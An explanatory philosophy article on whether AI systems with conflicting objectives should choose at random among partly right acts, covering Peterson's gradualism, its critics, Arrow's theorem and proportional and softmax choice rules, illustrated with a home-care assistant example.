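# Probabilistic choice among partly right acts in AI systems with conflicting objectives

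## Conflicting objectives and choice by chance

Probabilistic choice among partly right acts is a way for an AI system to decide what to do when its objectives conflict. An objective is a single consideration that counts for or against an act, such as safety, privacy or equality. A common engineering method combines the objectives into one score by adding them and always chooses the act with the highest score. The probabilistic method instead gives every act that is at least somewhat right some chance of being chosen, and a single random draw determines which one the system performs. This method relies on the view that rightness comes in degrees, so an act can be partly right and partly wrong. The philosopher Martin Peterson has defended this view at length.

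Conflicts of this kind are common. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a Go-playing program may have one clearly defined objective, but they expect almost any system with a less restricted task to face several conflicting ones.

### Adding objectives into one score

The planning software of a self-driving car shows how the addition works. Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains that, at every time step, the planner calculates separate terms for each candidate trajectory's safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency. It multiplies each term by a weight, adds up the results and picks the trajectory with the best total. This total is a scalar objective, a single number that combines the separate terms. Engineers choose the weights by trying them out in test scenarios. Wang adds that nobody claims these weights amount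 to a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

Peterson, in *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013), gives a case small enough to work through by hand. Someone has to choose between two worlds. In the first, Alice has 100 units of wellbeing and Bob has 50; in the second, each of them has 60. The first world contains more wellbeing, 150 units against 120. The second is more equal, and Peterson plots it at 100 on a scale of equality where the first world stands at 50. Let *w* be the weight on wellbeing and 1 − *w* the weight on equality. The scores are then:

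- Alice 100, Bob 50: 150*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 100*w*
- Alice 60, Bob 60: 120*w* + 100(1 − *w*) = 100 + 20*w*

The two worlds score the same at *w* = 0.625. With a weight of 0.60 the equal world scores higher, 112 to 110, and with a weight of 0.65 the unequal world does, 115 to 113, though nothing about Alice or Bob has changed. The units matter as much as the weights. If equality ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, the tie would fall at about 0.14. An instruction that wellbeing should count for 60 per cent therefore has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scales, and fixing them largely decides between Alice and Bob.

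A utilitarian, who cares only about the sum of wellbeing, chooses the first world, while many egalitarians choose the second. Peterson thinks that both worlds are a little bit right and a little bit wrong, because each is best in one respect and neither respect trumps the other. He argues that any claim about how 150 and 50 compare overall with 120 and 100 is a substantial moral claim that cannot be derived from arithmetic alone, though he does not deny that a formula can combine the two numbers. Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness*, accept that the objectives clash in this case but hold that the final verdict on each act should still be simply "right" or simply "wrong".

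Weighted sums also have a purely mathematical limit. Suppose that three acts score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. The middle act is a real compromise, and neither of the others beats it on both objectives. But if the weights sum to 1, its weighted score is always 4, while the better of the two extreme acts scores at least 5, so no pair of weights will select it. Vamplew and colleagues show that a linear weighting cannot favour trade-offs which lie in a concave part of the range of best compromises. They add that a single number cannot represent some priorities, such as a strict ordering in which any gain in one objective outranks every gain in another. A different formula can fix the first problem, since scoring each act by its worst objective, for instance, would select (4, 4). But this still uses one formula in place of a moral judgement, and Peterson's objection applies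 to every such formula, linear or not.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Why should anyone think that the right weights might not exist, as opposed to being hard to find? The usual answer starts from pairs of options that seem to resist ranking. Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. (Usage varies. Wang calls this relation incommensurability, and so does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which keeps "incomparable" for the narrower case where no positive relation of value holds between the options at all.)

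The standard test is called the small-improvement argument. In Joseph Raz's example, which the encyclopedia retells, a person is choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, say with a little more money, would be better than the musical one, just as adding a gram to one side tips a level balance. To many people it does not seem better, so the two original careers were not equal.

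The same test works on Alice and Bob. A system with a weight of exactly 0.625 has a tie, and one more unit for Alice breaks it, but someone who finds the case hard will probably still find it hard when Alice has 101. A weighted sum can produce ties but never incomparability, which is why Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers cannot recognise hard choices. Replacing the weights with Pareto optimisation does not help, because it only removes options that some alternative at least matches on every objective and beats on at least one. It keeps both of Peterson's worlds, but it also keeps both options in cases where nobody would hesitate, such as Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

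Wang sketches a remedy. An agent could use several scoring models, each with slightly different but acceptable weights, and treat a choice as hard when the models disagree. Models with weights of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 on wellbeing would split evenly between Alice and Bob, and they would still split if Alice had one more unit, as the small-improvement test requires. Wang has not tested the idea in a working system, and someone would still have to decide which weights are acceptable.

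Philosophers disagree about what these hard cases are. Ruth Chang holds that some pairs, such as the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. John Broome and others think that one of the ordinary relations (better, worse or equal) holds, but that our words are too vague to determine which. Others think that we could rank the options if we knew more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open, and an argument for choosing by chance should not depend on one answer. Such an argument also needs the further claim that rightness comes in degrees, which has its own supporting arguments. Peterson concedes in *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023) that one could accept parity or incomparability among values and still call every act that no alternative beats entirely right.

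### What a random choice is

To choose by chance, an agent first assigns a probability to each available act, with the probabilities summing to 1. It then uses a randomising device once and performs the act that the device selects. The device can be a coin if there are two equally probable acts. With more acts, a computer can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per act, each as long as that act's probability, and draw a random number from the interval. The number selects the act whose segment it falls in.

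Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, describes the first step as expanding the agent's options to include any lottery over the acts, as well as the acts themselves. In the second step, he says, the act must depend causally on the randomizing device, so the agent gives up some of its authority over what it does. Game theorists call such a lottery a mixed strategy. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, calls the status of mixed strategies in theories of rational choice "thorny" and concludes that they are hard to justify without accepting some difficult consequences.

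Choosing by chance is different from being uncertain about facts, though the two are easily confused. In Icard's opening example, a driver approaches a stop sign at an empty crossing and wonders whether a patrol officer is watching. The textbook response is to estimate the chance of an officer, weigh the fine against the time saved, and choose the better option, without tossing a coin. In Peterson's case, the wellbeing of Alice and Bob is known exactly, but someone could still toss a coin to choose between the two worlds.

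A person who answers the same question differently on different days may have changed their mind, made a slip, or wanted to randomise. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, review a decade of experiments that tried to separate the third explanation from the first two. In their own 2017 study, they asked the same question several times in a row and told participants they were doing so, which makes forgetting or a change of taste an unlikely explanation. Even so, 71 per cent gave differing answers, almost only where neither option was clearly better, and 29 per cent were willing to pay for a coin flip to decide for them.

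One experiment in the review, by Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher, comes close to the case of Alice and Bob. Participants could take €7.50 for themselves alone, take €5 each for themselves and another person, or toss a coin to decide. About a third chose the coin. When both options were goods for the participant alone, the share fell to 6 per cent. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated the 2017 design in *Beyond Noise* and again found that choices kept varying. The variation was associated with conflict between salient features of the options, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes, and was not explained by the difficulty of the task.

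These results show that people sometimes randomise deliberately, roughly when their objectives conflict, but they don't show that doing so is wise. Most of the choices involved modest sums of money, and Agranov and Ortoleva mention early findings that the same people who like to randomise over gains dislike it over losses. This makes it harder to extend the pattern to choices among harms.

For machines, the distinction depends on where the probabilities come from. A language model's answers can differ from run to run because software samples its words from a probability distribution, and a robot's movements can differ because a sensor is faulty. In neither case has anyone decided how likely each act should be. Wang points out that a 50/50 split in a system's probabilities may reflect missing information or two equally good options just as well as two incomparable ones, so the split is not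 a sign of a moral conflict.

### The home-care assistant

For example, an AI system that helps an elderly person at home might learn that the person has been skipping prescribed medication and wants nobody told. The user's health, privacy and freedom are separate objectives, and the system has four acts available.

| Act | In its favour | Against it | Degree of rightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: remind the user and keep the confidence | respects privacy and freedom | the user may go on skipping doses | 0.75 |
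| B: tell the nurse | brings in someone who can judge the medical risk | breaks the confidence | 0.6 |
| C: tell the daughter | someone close to the user may persuade them | breaks the confidence to a person with no medical role | 0.15 |
| D: lock the doors until the user takes the pills | none that could excuse it | imprisons the user | 0 |

The degree of rightness in the last column measures how right an act is given all the objectives, from 0 for entirely wrong to 1 for entirely right. Acts A, B and C are partly right, and D is entirely wrong. Peterson uses the same scale, on which an act that leaves Alice with 50 units and Bob with 49 might be right to degree 0.99, and one that leaves Alice with 99 and Bob with 1 might be right to degree 0.5 or so.

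The four degrees in the table are assumed values, not measured in a real home or derived from a theory, and a different drug or a frailer user would call for different ones. They are also not probabilities. They add up to 1.5, and the 0.75 beside A does not mean that A has a 75 per cent chance of being the right act. To choose by chance, the assistant needs a rule that turns degrees into probabilities. One such rule gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4, C 0.1 and D 0. The assistant then draws a random number between 0 and 1. It reminds the user if the number is below 0.5, tells the nurse if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and tells the daughter if it is higher.

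One difficulty is that a single degree for each act looks much like the single score that Peterson rejects, and it ranks A above B. Andrić and Tanyi say it is unclear how anyone could merge the objectives into one degree without an exact rate of exchange between them. If the objectives can be merged, the assistant seems to have no reason to do anything but A.

In this case, those who favour choice by chance would have the assistant give A, B and C each some probability and rule out D. Those who favour maximising would have it always do A, because no other act is as right. Others would have it refer the decision to a person, or would have its designers forbid some of the acts in advance.

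## Why some hold that acts can be partly right

In the table for the home-care assistant, telling the nurse has a degree of rightness of 0.6. Most moral philosophers would not describe an act this way. Utilitarians, Kantians and many of their opponents agree that telling the nurse is either right or wrong, even if it is hard to find out which. If they are correct, an AI system has no partly right acts to choose among.

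### What gradualists claim

Peterson defines gradualism as two claims. The first, about language, is that we have, and ought to have, moral concepts such as "somewhat right", "a bit wrong" and "almost entirely right". The second, a moral claim, is that some of the acts people perform fit these descriptions. The first claim does not imply the second. "Partly right" could make sense even if every actual act were entirely right or entirely wrong, just as the word "unicorn" has a clear meaning although there are no unicorns. Peterson calls gradualism a hypothesis because it is new and untested, and he leaves open whether there are a few shades of rightness or infinitely many.

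On the binary view, right and wrong have no degrees, so an act with any moral status is either right or wrong, never partly both. Some acts may have no moral status, such as opening a door with the left hand instead of the right, and there may be tragic dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. A few philosophers reject both gradualism and the binary view. Alastair Norcross, for instance, ranks acts as better or worse and never calls any of them right, even to a degree.

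Gradualism is more controversial than the claim that some wrong acts are more serious than others, though the two are easily confused. Thomas Hurka, for example, describes some acts as "more seriously wrong" than others, on a scale that measures how much is at stake. Someone who holds the binary view can accept that murder is more seriously wrong than speeding, since both are still simply wrong.

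Gradualism also differs from the view that "right" is vague. A concept is vague if we can line up a series of cases, each almost the same as the next, and find no sharp point at which the concept stops applying. Tom Dougherty's example is a noisy party, which is clearly acceptable at 8 pm, clearly wrong at 3 am and unclear at midnight. A gradualist can accept such cases, but gradualism doesn't depend on them. Suppose an act is entirely right when none of the agent's obligations conflict, and somewhat right and somewhat wrong when they do. The boundary between these two kinds of act is then sharp. The home-care assistant's act is of the second kind because keeping the confidence puts the user's health at risk, and this would be so even if everyone knew exactly how to use the word "right".

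Finally, everyone accepts that things can be partly good and partly bad. Peterson mentions *The Magic Flute*, which has great music and a weak libretto. This does not show that acts can be partly right, because a theory can start from finely graded values and still judge acts by a yes-or-no test, such as whether any available act would have been better.

Gradualism has few precedents. John Stuart Mill wrote that acts are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", and if we take him literally, an act that produces half as much happiness as the best alternative is half right. Peterson thinks this was a slip, since Mill never used the idea again. Ted Lockhart came closer in 2000 when he suggested that an act is more right if it accords with more of our duties, other things being equal. But his official definition compares acts two at a time, counting one as right and the other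 as wrong, so it allows no degrees of rightness when only two acts are available.

### How people use the words

Peterson tested the claim about language with three online surveys, reasoning that how competent speakers use a word is normally a good guide to its meaning. The respondents were 715 and 578 students in engineering ethics classes at Texas A&M University, and 182 American voters. In the first survey, students rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. The statement that rightness and wrongness come in degrees averaged 5.7, close to the 5.9 for colours and far above the 2.7 for mathematical truth.

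He also described particular acts, including one in which an airline captain's engines malfunction after the plane flies through volcanic ash. To prevent panic, the captain tells the passengers that they are diverting because of bad weather. In the first survey, 71.5 per cent called this right to some degree but also wrong to some degree. In contrast, 91.3 per cent said that a man who lied about his qualifications to get a job had simply acted wrongly, so respondents did not choose the middle answer for every act. Only 4 per cent of the students in this survey consistently used "right" and "wrong" without degrees.

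Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The general statement about degrees included the claim that the boundary between right and wrong "is not always sharp", so a respondent who thought only that "right" is vague had a reason to agree with it. The results also depended heavily on whether respondents were given answers to choose from. In the third survey, Peterson described a woman who pressures and deceives her 80-year-old father into having a COVID vaccination. Of the respondents who chose from a list, 46.5 per cent took the gradualist answer, but only 16.1 per cent of those who wrote their own answers expressed a similar view.

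For three other stories, Peterson gave half the respondents longer answer options, which mentioned reasons for and against the act and then gave a verdict "on balance". The gradualist share fell from 55.8 to 19.5 per cent for the captain and from 49.5 to 12.6 per cent for a man who speeds to get his wife to hospital, but it rose from 10.5 to 27.6 per cent for the dishonest job applicant. Peterson finds no obvious explanation. The two falls would make sense if many people had used "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree" to mean that there was something to be said on each side, and had a more definite overall verdict in mind. The rise does not fit that explanation, so it remains unclear what people meant by that answer.

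The surveys are mainly evidence about language. They can show that people have the concept of a partly right act. Whether any act is partly right is a moral question, which Peterson addresses with a separate argument.

### The argument from deontic leaps

"Deontic" means having to do with right and wrong. A deontic leap, in the sense of Peterson's 2013 book, happens when the verdict on an act fails to reflect every moral consideration that bears on it. He credits the idea to Nicolas Espinoza. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

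1. Sometimes two objectives conflict, and there is no exact rate at which one converts into the other.
2. An act can then be right with respect to one objective and wrong with respect to the other.
3. The final verdict on the act ought to reflect every objective that bears on it.
4. If the only verdicts are "right" and "wrong", whichever we give will reflect only the objectives on the winning side.
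5. So a binary verdict on such an act involves a leap, and we need verdicts that come in degrees.

In the home-care case, the leap is from "keeping the confidence is right as far as privacy is concerned" to "keeping the confidence is right". The second statement leaves out that the user may still be skipping doses. Calling every available act wrong would be no better, because that would leave out what is right about each of them.

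Peterson contrasts ethics with football. In football, the same team wins whether the score is 3–1 or 4–1, and the losing side's goal makes no difference to the outcome. In ethics, he says, there is a real difference between the two scores, and the final verdict has to recognise every goal that either side scores.

One of Peterson's own examples shows a drawback of recognising every goal. The options are to give Alice 99 units and Bob 1, to give Alice 50 and Bob 49, or to leave both with nothing. Equality counts in favour of the third option, and Peterson suggests that it might be right to degree 0.5, the same as the 99–1 split. The number is only an illustration, but his argument requires some degree above 0. Many people would call it entirely wrong to leave two people with nothing when each could have had about 50.

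The home-care table has a similar problem. It gives a degree of 0 to locking the doors until the user takes the pills, yet doing so would protect the user's health, which is one of the assistant's objectives. In his 2013 book, Peterson calls an act "entirely wrong" only when there is a reason against it and none in its favour. To keep the 0, a gradualist has to say that some acts are so bad that the reasons for them no longer count. That may well be true, but it is very close to what Peterson objects to in the binary view, where a losing objective no longer affects the verdict.

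### Recording the losing objective somewhere else

Most of the critics attack the third step. Thomas Schmidt proposes keeping the verdict binary and mentioning the conflict alongside it. Andrić and Tanyi apply this proposal to Alice and Bob. Their full moral description of the case includes both objectives. The first option is right as regards wellbeing and wrong as regards equality, the second is the reverse, and if neither option is more important on balance, either is right all things considered. They point out that the football comparison can even support their side. A win depends on the goals, but nobody thinks the word "won" is defective because it leaves out the score, which anyone can look up.

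They also distinguish outweighing an objective from annihilating it. An outweighed objective still exists and can determine the verdict in the next case, or in this one if the facts change. Roger Crisp similarly argues that a person who gave equality its full weight while deciding has not forgotten it merely because her conclusion is the single word "right".

Peterson had also tried to support the third step with a distinction from Philippa Foot. Foot calls the fact that someone is breaking a promise an "evidential" consideration, and the fact that something immoral is being done a "verdictive" one. Peterson allows evidential considerations to disappear from the final verdict, but not verdictive ones. Andrić and Tanyi reply that Foot's verdictive consideration is itself the overall verdict, so it can't also be something that the overall verdict has to reflect. Peterson needs an intermediate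 kind of reason, such as "this is wrong as far as promises are concerned". Jonathan Dancy denies that such reasons exist. On his view, the broken promise is the reason, and calling it wrong adds nothing.

In a 2016 reply to several critics, Peterson insists, against Schmidt, that the last line of a moral analysis should contain only verdicts of right and wrong. He compares the act that gives Alice 50 and Bob 49 with one that would be best for both wellbeing and equality. Only the first involves a conflict, but on Schmidt's account the final verdict could be "right" in both cases, with the difference appearing only in supplementary remarks. Schmidt accepts that the agent need not consult those remarks again when deciding how to act. Peterson compares this with a person who can only believe or disbelieve, and who fully believes that it won't rain although she has some good reason to think it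 will. She should leave her umbrella at home, exactly as if she had no such reason. Peterson finds it implausible that the reason should make no practical difference, and he thinks that a moral conflict, if it matters, should also affect what the agent does.

In his answer to Crisp, Peterson says the difference is that an agent who accepts degrees of rightness can give each partly right act some chance of being chosen. He offers this as the reason for making the conflict part of the verdict itself.

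This is the weakest part of the case for gradualism for anyone asking whether an AI system should choose by chance. The argument is circular if degrees of rightness are credible because they support choosing by chance, and choosing by chance is reasonable because of degrees of rightness. A conflict can also affect behaviour without a random choice. An assistant that tells the nurse can explain to the user why it broke the confidence and look for an arrangement that avoids the same conflict next month, while still judging that telling the nurse was simply right.

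### Can the best available act be partly wrong?

Peterson holds that an act is entirely right only if it is best with respect to every objective. Frances Howard-Snyder tests this on a case adapted from W. D. Ross. A driver who has promised to meet a friend for lunch hits a child who has run into the road. He could not have prevented the accident, he has no working phone, and the child will die without help. If he stays to help, he breaks his promise, so staying is not entirely right by Peterson's standard.

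Howard-Snyder thinks it is plainly entirely right for the man to stay, even though he misses lunch with a friend. Anyone would advise him to stay, and nobody should blame him for missing lunch. He may regret letting his friend down, but he would feel the same regret if a flood had blocked the road, and then he would have done nothing wrong. She adds that a critic who calls an act partly wrong should be able to tell the agent what would have been entirely right, and when objectives conflict there is no such act.

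Andrić and Tanyi raise the same difficulty about blame. If every available act is partly wrong, an agent without an excuse is blameworthy whatever she does, which seems unfair. A gradualist could say that the lack of an entirely right act is itself an excuse, but that would excuse even the worst of the partly wrong acts in the same situation. They also doubt that a list of degrees of rightness helps someone decide what to do. The obvious answer is to do whatever is most right, but they question whether morality demands anything less than entirely right.

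Peterson accepts the consequence. He believes in genuine dilemmas and compares the agent to a student who isn't able to earn an A. A teacher can state what an A requires even if this student could not have earned one. Likewise, the standard for entirely right acts stays fixed even when no available act meets it. He therefore gives up the principle that "ought" implies "can". The comparison is imperfect, because other students do earn As, while no agent could have done better in a true conflict. "Entirely right" may therefore describe an ideal more than a moral requirement.

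If so, part of this dispute is about words. Peterson and Howard-Snyder can agree that staying with the child is the most right act and that the broken promise is a pity. They still disagree about how to choose, since they disagree about whether anything could justify the driver in leaving.

Howard-Snyder does not object to degrees of rightness as such. She imagines telling her teenage sons not to drink, to phone her for a lift if they do, and whatever happens not to drive home drunk. This advice ranks the sons' options, and she thinks it makes sense to call the second-best act less right than the best and more right than the worst, even when there is only one objective. Campbell Brown combines a binary "right" with a comparative "more right than". On his view, if someone can bring about 1, 2 or 3 units of some good, bringing about 3 is right and the other acts are wrong, but bringing about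 2 is more right than bringing about 1.

Peterson finds Howard-Snyder's point about advice largely convincing, though he says her notion differs from his because on her account some act is always entirely right. He rejects Brown's proposal for cases with several objectives because it would require the agent always to perform one of the best acts. This too is an objection about how to choose acts. Brown's proposal still allows degrees of rightness in describing them, and a designer whose system always takes the best act could adopt it without changing the system.

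### Consequences, duties and Arrow's theorem

In 2025 Peterson gave another kind of argument for gradualism, which starts from whole moral theories instead of single objectives. He calls the view that both consequences and duties make acts right or wrong "dutilitarianism", and intends it as a compromise between utilitarianism and duty ethics. He argues that this compromise is incoherent unless rightness comes in degrees. Seidel (2026) sets out the steps of the argument and criticizes it in *How to make progress in moral theory?*

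Peterson takes his main tool from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who studied how to combine voters' rankings of options into one ranking for a society. Peterson puts moral theories in the place of the voters and acts in the place of the options. He then asks for a method of combining the theories that meets four conditions:

- Ordering: the combined ranking is complete, so that of any two acts one ranks at least as high as the other, and it is transitive, so that it never runs in a circle.
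- Independence: the combined ranking of two acts depends only on how the theories rank those two.
- Dominance: if every theory ranks one act above another, so does the combined ranking.
- Nondictatorship: no single theory gets its way in every comparison, whatever the others imply.

With three or more acts, no method can meet all four conditions. To see why in the home-care assistant's case, suppose a theory about consequences ranks telling the nurse first, telling the daughter second and keeping the confidence last, while a theory about duties ranks keeping the confidence first, telling the nurse second and telling the daughter last. Both theories rank telling the nurse above telling the daughter, so by Dominance the combined ranking does too, but they disagree about where keeping the confidence belongs.

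Treating each disagreement as a tie does not work. Keeping the confidence would then tie with telling the nurse and with telling the daughter, so those two acts would have to tie with each other, even though they are not equally right.

Ranking telling the nurse first, keeping the confidence second and telling the daughter last looks like a fair compromise, but it cannot satisfy both Independence and Dominance. Suppose the daughter turns out to be a doctor, and both theories now rank telling her just above telling the nurse, with no other change. Each theory still compares keeping the confidence with the other two acts as before, so by Independence the combined ranking must do the same. It therefore still puts telling the nurse above keeping the confidence, and keeping the confidence above telling the daughter. This places telling the nurse above telling the daughter, which violates Dominance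 because both theories now rank those acts the other way. A tie between keeping the confidence and just one of the other acts fails for the same reason. The combined ranking must therefore follow the same theory when comparing keeping the confidence with each of the other acts, and Arrow's theorem extends this result to any finite number of theories.

Peterson thinks that a combined theory that only repeats one of its parts is not a compromise. He therefore drops the completeness requirement from the Ordering condition. In the example, the nurse would still rank above the daughter, but keeping the confidence would not be ranked against either. He thinks this creates a grey area in which an act's status is either indeterminate or partly right and partly wrong, and he considers the second reading more tenable.

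Seidel suggests giving up Independence instead of a complete ranking, since many theories, especially about population, already violate Independence by assessing all the options together. An incomplete ranking also doesn't by itself imply that acts can be partly right, since the binary view, as Peterson concedes, allows for incomparable options. Moreover, degrees of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.15 rank all three acts completely, so anyone who assigns them restores the complete ranking Peterson gave up. They might still avoid Arrow's theorem, which covers only methods that use rankings and ignore how strongly each theory favours an act. But a weighted sum also uses that information, so it avoids the theorem too.

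Seidel's main objection is that a "dictator" among theories may be harmless. A voter whose preferences always match the election result might be controlling the result, or she might just be predicting it very well. Arrow's theorem does not distinguish the two, because it concerns only whether the rankings match. A moral theory is also supposed to explain why acts are right. Even if the combined theory always gives the same verdicts as utilitarianism, an act that both theories approve of could be right because it fulfils a duty, so both consequences and duties would help explain why acts are right.

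Seidel adds that there are many ways to combine versions of the two theories. The theorem shows that each combination has a dominant member, but that member might be a utilitarian theory in some combinations and a theory of duty in others. Dutilitarianism as a family could then still be a compromise.

These points show that Peterson's argument does not force a dutilitarian to accept degrees of rightness. They are less helpful to someone who wanted a compromise about what to do. If duties explain verdicts only where utilitarianism would have given the same verdict, then the utilitarian verdict stands whenever the two conflict. And a person who has to act on one combined theory gets little help from knowing that a different combination would have favoured the other side.

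Even if an argument of this kind showed that dutilitarians ought to be gradualists, anyone with independent grounds to reject gradualism could conclude that dutilitarianism is false. Seidel cites Erik Carlson, who has argued that there are such grounds and that gradualism may not even be coherent. Seidel sympathises with the wish for more nuanced verdicts but would first try less drastic ways of getting them. Philosophers can already distinguish whether an act was wrong from whether the agent deserves blame, and what she ought to have done given the facts from what she ought to have done given her evidence.

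### From degrees of rightness to a choice

Even if gradualism is true and the degrees in the home-care table are correct, the assistant still has to decide what to do. Peterson lists several rules that a conscientious agent might follow, and they give different results. If any act that is not entirely wrong is permissible, the assistant may keep the confidence, tell the nurse or tell the daughter. If only the most right act is permissible, it must keep the confidence. If an act is permissible as long as it is not more wrong than right, the assistant may tell the nurse (0.6) but not the daughter (0.15). There may also be no fact about whether a partly right act is permissible. Under the rule Peterson himself has favoured, the assistant must choose at random, with probabilities that reflect the degrees.

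Brown doubts that this last rule follows naturally from gradualism. A person whose evidence is evenly balanced can divide her belief, half for a claim and half against it, but she can't divide an act that way. If she tosses a coin, she performs one act completely and the other not at all.

Peterson replies with the example of two campus canteens, each better in one respect. Over a year, someone who chooses between them at random will eat in each about half the time. He grants that she can only go to one on a single day, but says her action is still spread over both while she is uncertain which she will enter. This describes her expectations more than what she does, and it supports his view least for choices that come up only once.

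Andrić and Tanyi reject degrees of overall rightness, but they point out that they could still consistently adopt Peterson's method of random choice, because it bases its probabilities on how each act does on the separate objectives and not on whether the act is right overall.

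## Rules that turn degrees of rightness into probabilities

Peterson advises choosing at random, though he has been firmer about this in some works than in others. In 2016 he wrote that a rational and morally motivated person facing a conflict would randomise over every act that is right to some degree above zero, because this gives each conflicting objective its due. In 2022 he listed random choice as one of five possible answers and endorsed none of them. A year later, in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, he defended random choice as one of the book's main claims.

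### What Peterson advises

*Rational Choice for Gradualists* (2023), the book's chapter on choice, gives each of the five answers a name. The threshold criterion, for example, permits every act that is at least as right as it is wrong. Peterson defends the probabilistic criterion, under which a partly right act is permissible if and only if the agent chooses it at random, with a probability that reflects its degree of rightness.

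The "only if" makes this criterion strict, since whether an act is permissible then depends partly on how the assistant came to do it. The most right thing the home-care assistant can do is remind the user and keep the confidence (act A, with a degree of 0.75). But an assistant that always does A is not choosing at random, so by this criterion it acts impermissibly every time, even though no available act is more right. Telling the nurse (act B, 0.6) is permissible after a suitable draw and impermissible without one.

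Peterson makes an exception for courts. When the law leaves it indeterminate how a judge should decide, he wants the judge to follow precedent, so that similar cases get similar treatment. If there is no precedent, he thinks it is indeterminate what the judge ought to do.

This exception matters for AI systems because the same assistant may run in ten thousand homes, and a random draw will lead it to tell one user's daughter and keep another user's secret in identical situations. Every user faces the same chances, but so would every defendant if judges tossed coins, and Peterson doesn't accept that for defendants. A company that deploys the assistant looks more like a court than like a person deciding where to have lunch. Unless something else about courts explains the exception, such as the need for people to know the law in advance, Peterson's reason for it seems to cover widely used AI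 systems too.

### The general form of the rule

Let *r*(*a*) be the degree of rightness of an act *a*, and *p*(*a*) the probability that the agent gives it. An inclusive random rule is any way of setting the probabilities so that they add up to 1 and meet one condition:

*p*(*a*) > 0 if and only if *r*(*a*) > 0

Peterson's 2016 wording requires only this. His later criterion adds that the probability should "reflect" the degree of rightness, which presumably means at least that a more right act should not get a smaller probability than a less right one. Many rules satisfy both requirements.

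The condition cannot be met if every available act is entirely wrong, because every act must then have a chance of 0 and the chances cannot add up to 1. A designer has to decide separately what the system does in that case.

A second difficulty is that the condition gives every partly right act a chance even when another act is entirely right. If the degrees are 1 and 0.99 and the chances are proportional to them, the agent does the slightly wrong act almost half the time for no reason. Peterson's criterion restricts only partly right acts, so an agent that always does the entirely right act complies with it. We could therefore tell the agent to choose at random only when no act is entirely right.

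The drawback of this repair is that a small change in an act's outcome can greatly change its probability. Take the three-act example where Alice and Bob get 99 units and 1, 50 and 49, or nothing. Peterson suggests degrees of 0.99 for the compromise and 0.5 for each of the other acts. These add up to 1.99, so with proportional chances the compromise has a probability of 0.99/1.99, or 49.7 per cent. If the compromise gave Bob 50 units instead of 49, its total would equal the highest available, 100 units, and its distribution would be perfectly equal. It would be best in both respects and so entirely right, and the repaired rule would select it every time, roughly doubling its probability because of one extra unit. Without the repair, though, the agent would leave both people with nothing about a quarter of the time, despite having an entirely right option.

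### Equal, proportional and softmax chances

The simplest inclusive rule gives the same chance to every act with a degree above 0. The home-care assistant would do A, B or C with a probability of one third each, and would never lock the doors (act D). This rule needs very little information, but its probabilities hardly seem to reflect the degrees, since telling the daughter, with a degree of 0.15, is as likely as reminding the user.

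The proportional rule divides each act's degree by the sum of all the degrees:

*p*(*a*) = *r*(*a*) / (sum of *r* over all available acts)

In the home-care case the degrees add up to 0.75 + 0.6 + 0.15 + 0 = 1.5, and dividing each degree by this sum gives A a probability of 50 per cent, B 40 per cent, C 10 per cent and D zero. This is the most natural reading of "reflects". If the degrees already add up to 1, as with two acts right to degrees 0.6 and 0.4, they can serve directly as the probabilities, but in most cases the division is necessary.

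The division also discards information about how right the acts are overall. Three acts each get a probability of one third whether their degrees of rightness are all 0.05 or all 0.95. A designer who wants the assistant to stop when every option is bad has to make it check the degrees themselves before the draw.

In a thousand homes with this same problem, the proportional rule would lead the assistant to tell about a hundred daughters, although telling the daughter is much more wrong than right. Applying the threshold criterion first would avoid this by removing C, leaving a random choice between A and B with chances of 55.6 and 44.4 per cent. But this would no longer be an inclusive random rule. It would also abandon Peterson's reason for randomising, since the reasons for telling the daughter would no longer give that act any chance of being chosen.

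Machine-learning engineers often use another formula, called softmax:

*p*(*a*) = exp(*r*(*a*)/*T*) / (sum of exp(*r*/*T*) over all available acts)

Here exp is the exponential function and *T*, the "temperature", is a positive number that the designer chooses. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials for A, B, C and D are about 1,808, 403, 4.5 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives chances of about 81.6, 18.2, 0.2 and 0.05 per cent.

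The last of these is the chance that the assistant locks the doors. The exponential of 0 is 1, so softmax gives every act some chance, however wrong it is. With a chance of 0.05 per cent, if ten thousand assistants each faced this choice once, we could expect four or five of them to imprison their users. Softmax as it stands is therefore not an inclusive random rule, but it becomes one if the designer removes D before doing the calculation, which hardly changes the other chances.

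The temperature strongly affects the chances. At a temperature of 1, they are about 35, 30, 19 and 16 per cent, so the assistant would lock the doors roughly one time in six. At 0.01, it would do A practically every time. Softmax can thus produce anything from nearly equal chances to what is practically maximising, and the degrees of rightness don't determine which temperature the assistant should use. Peterson's complaint that the weights in a scalar objective hide a moral judgement therefore applies to the temperature too.

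### What the degrees have to measure

The equal-chances rule, the proportional rule and softmax all satisfy the choice axiom that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described in 1959. It holds that the ratio between the chances of two options should not depend on which other options are available. Under the proportional rule, for example, A has a 50 per cent chance and B has 40, a ratio of 1.25. If the daughter is away and cannot be told, their chances rise to 55.6 and 44.4 per cent, and the ratio is still 1.25.

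Luce proved that, if we set aside options with no chance at all, the axiom holds exactly when we can give each option a positive number *v* such that

*p*(*a*) = *v*(*a*) / (sum of *v* over all available options)

*v* is always 1 under equal chances, *r* under the proportional rule, and exp(*r*/*T*) under softmax. So someone who accepts the axiom knows what form the rule should take but still has to choose *v*.

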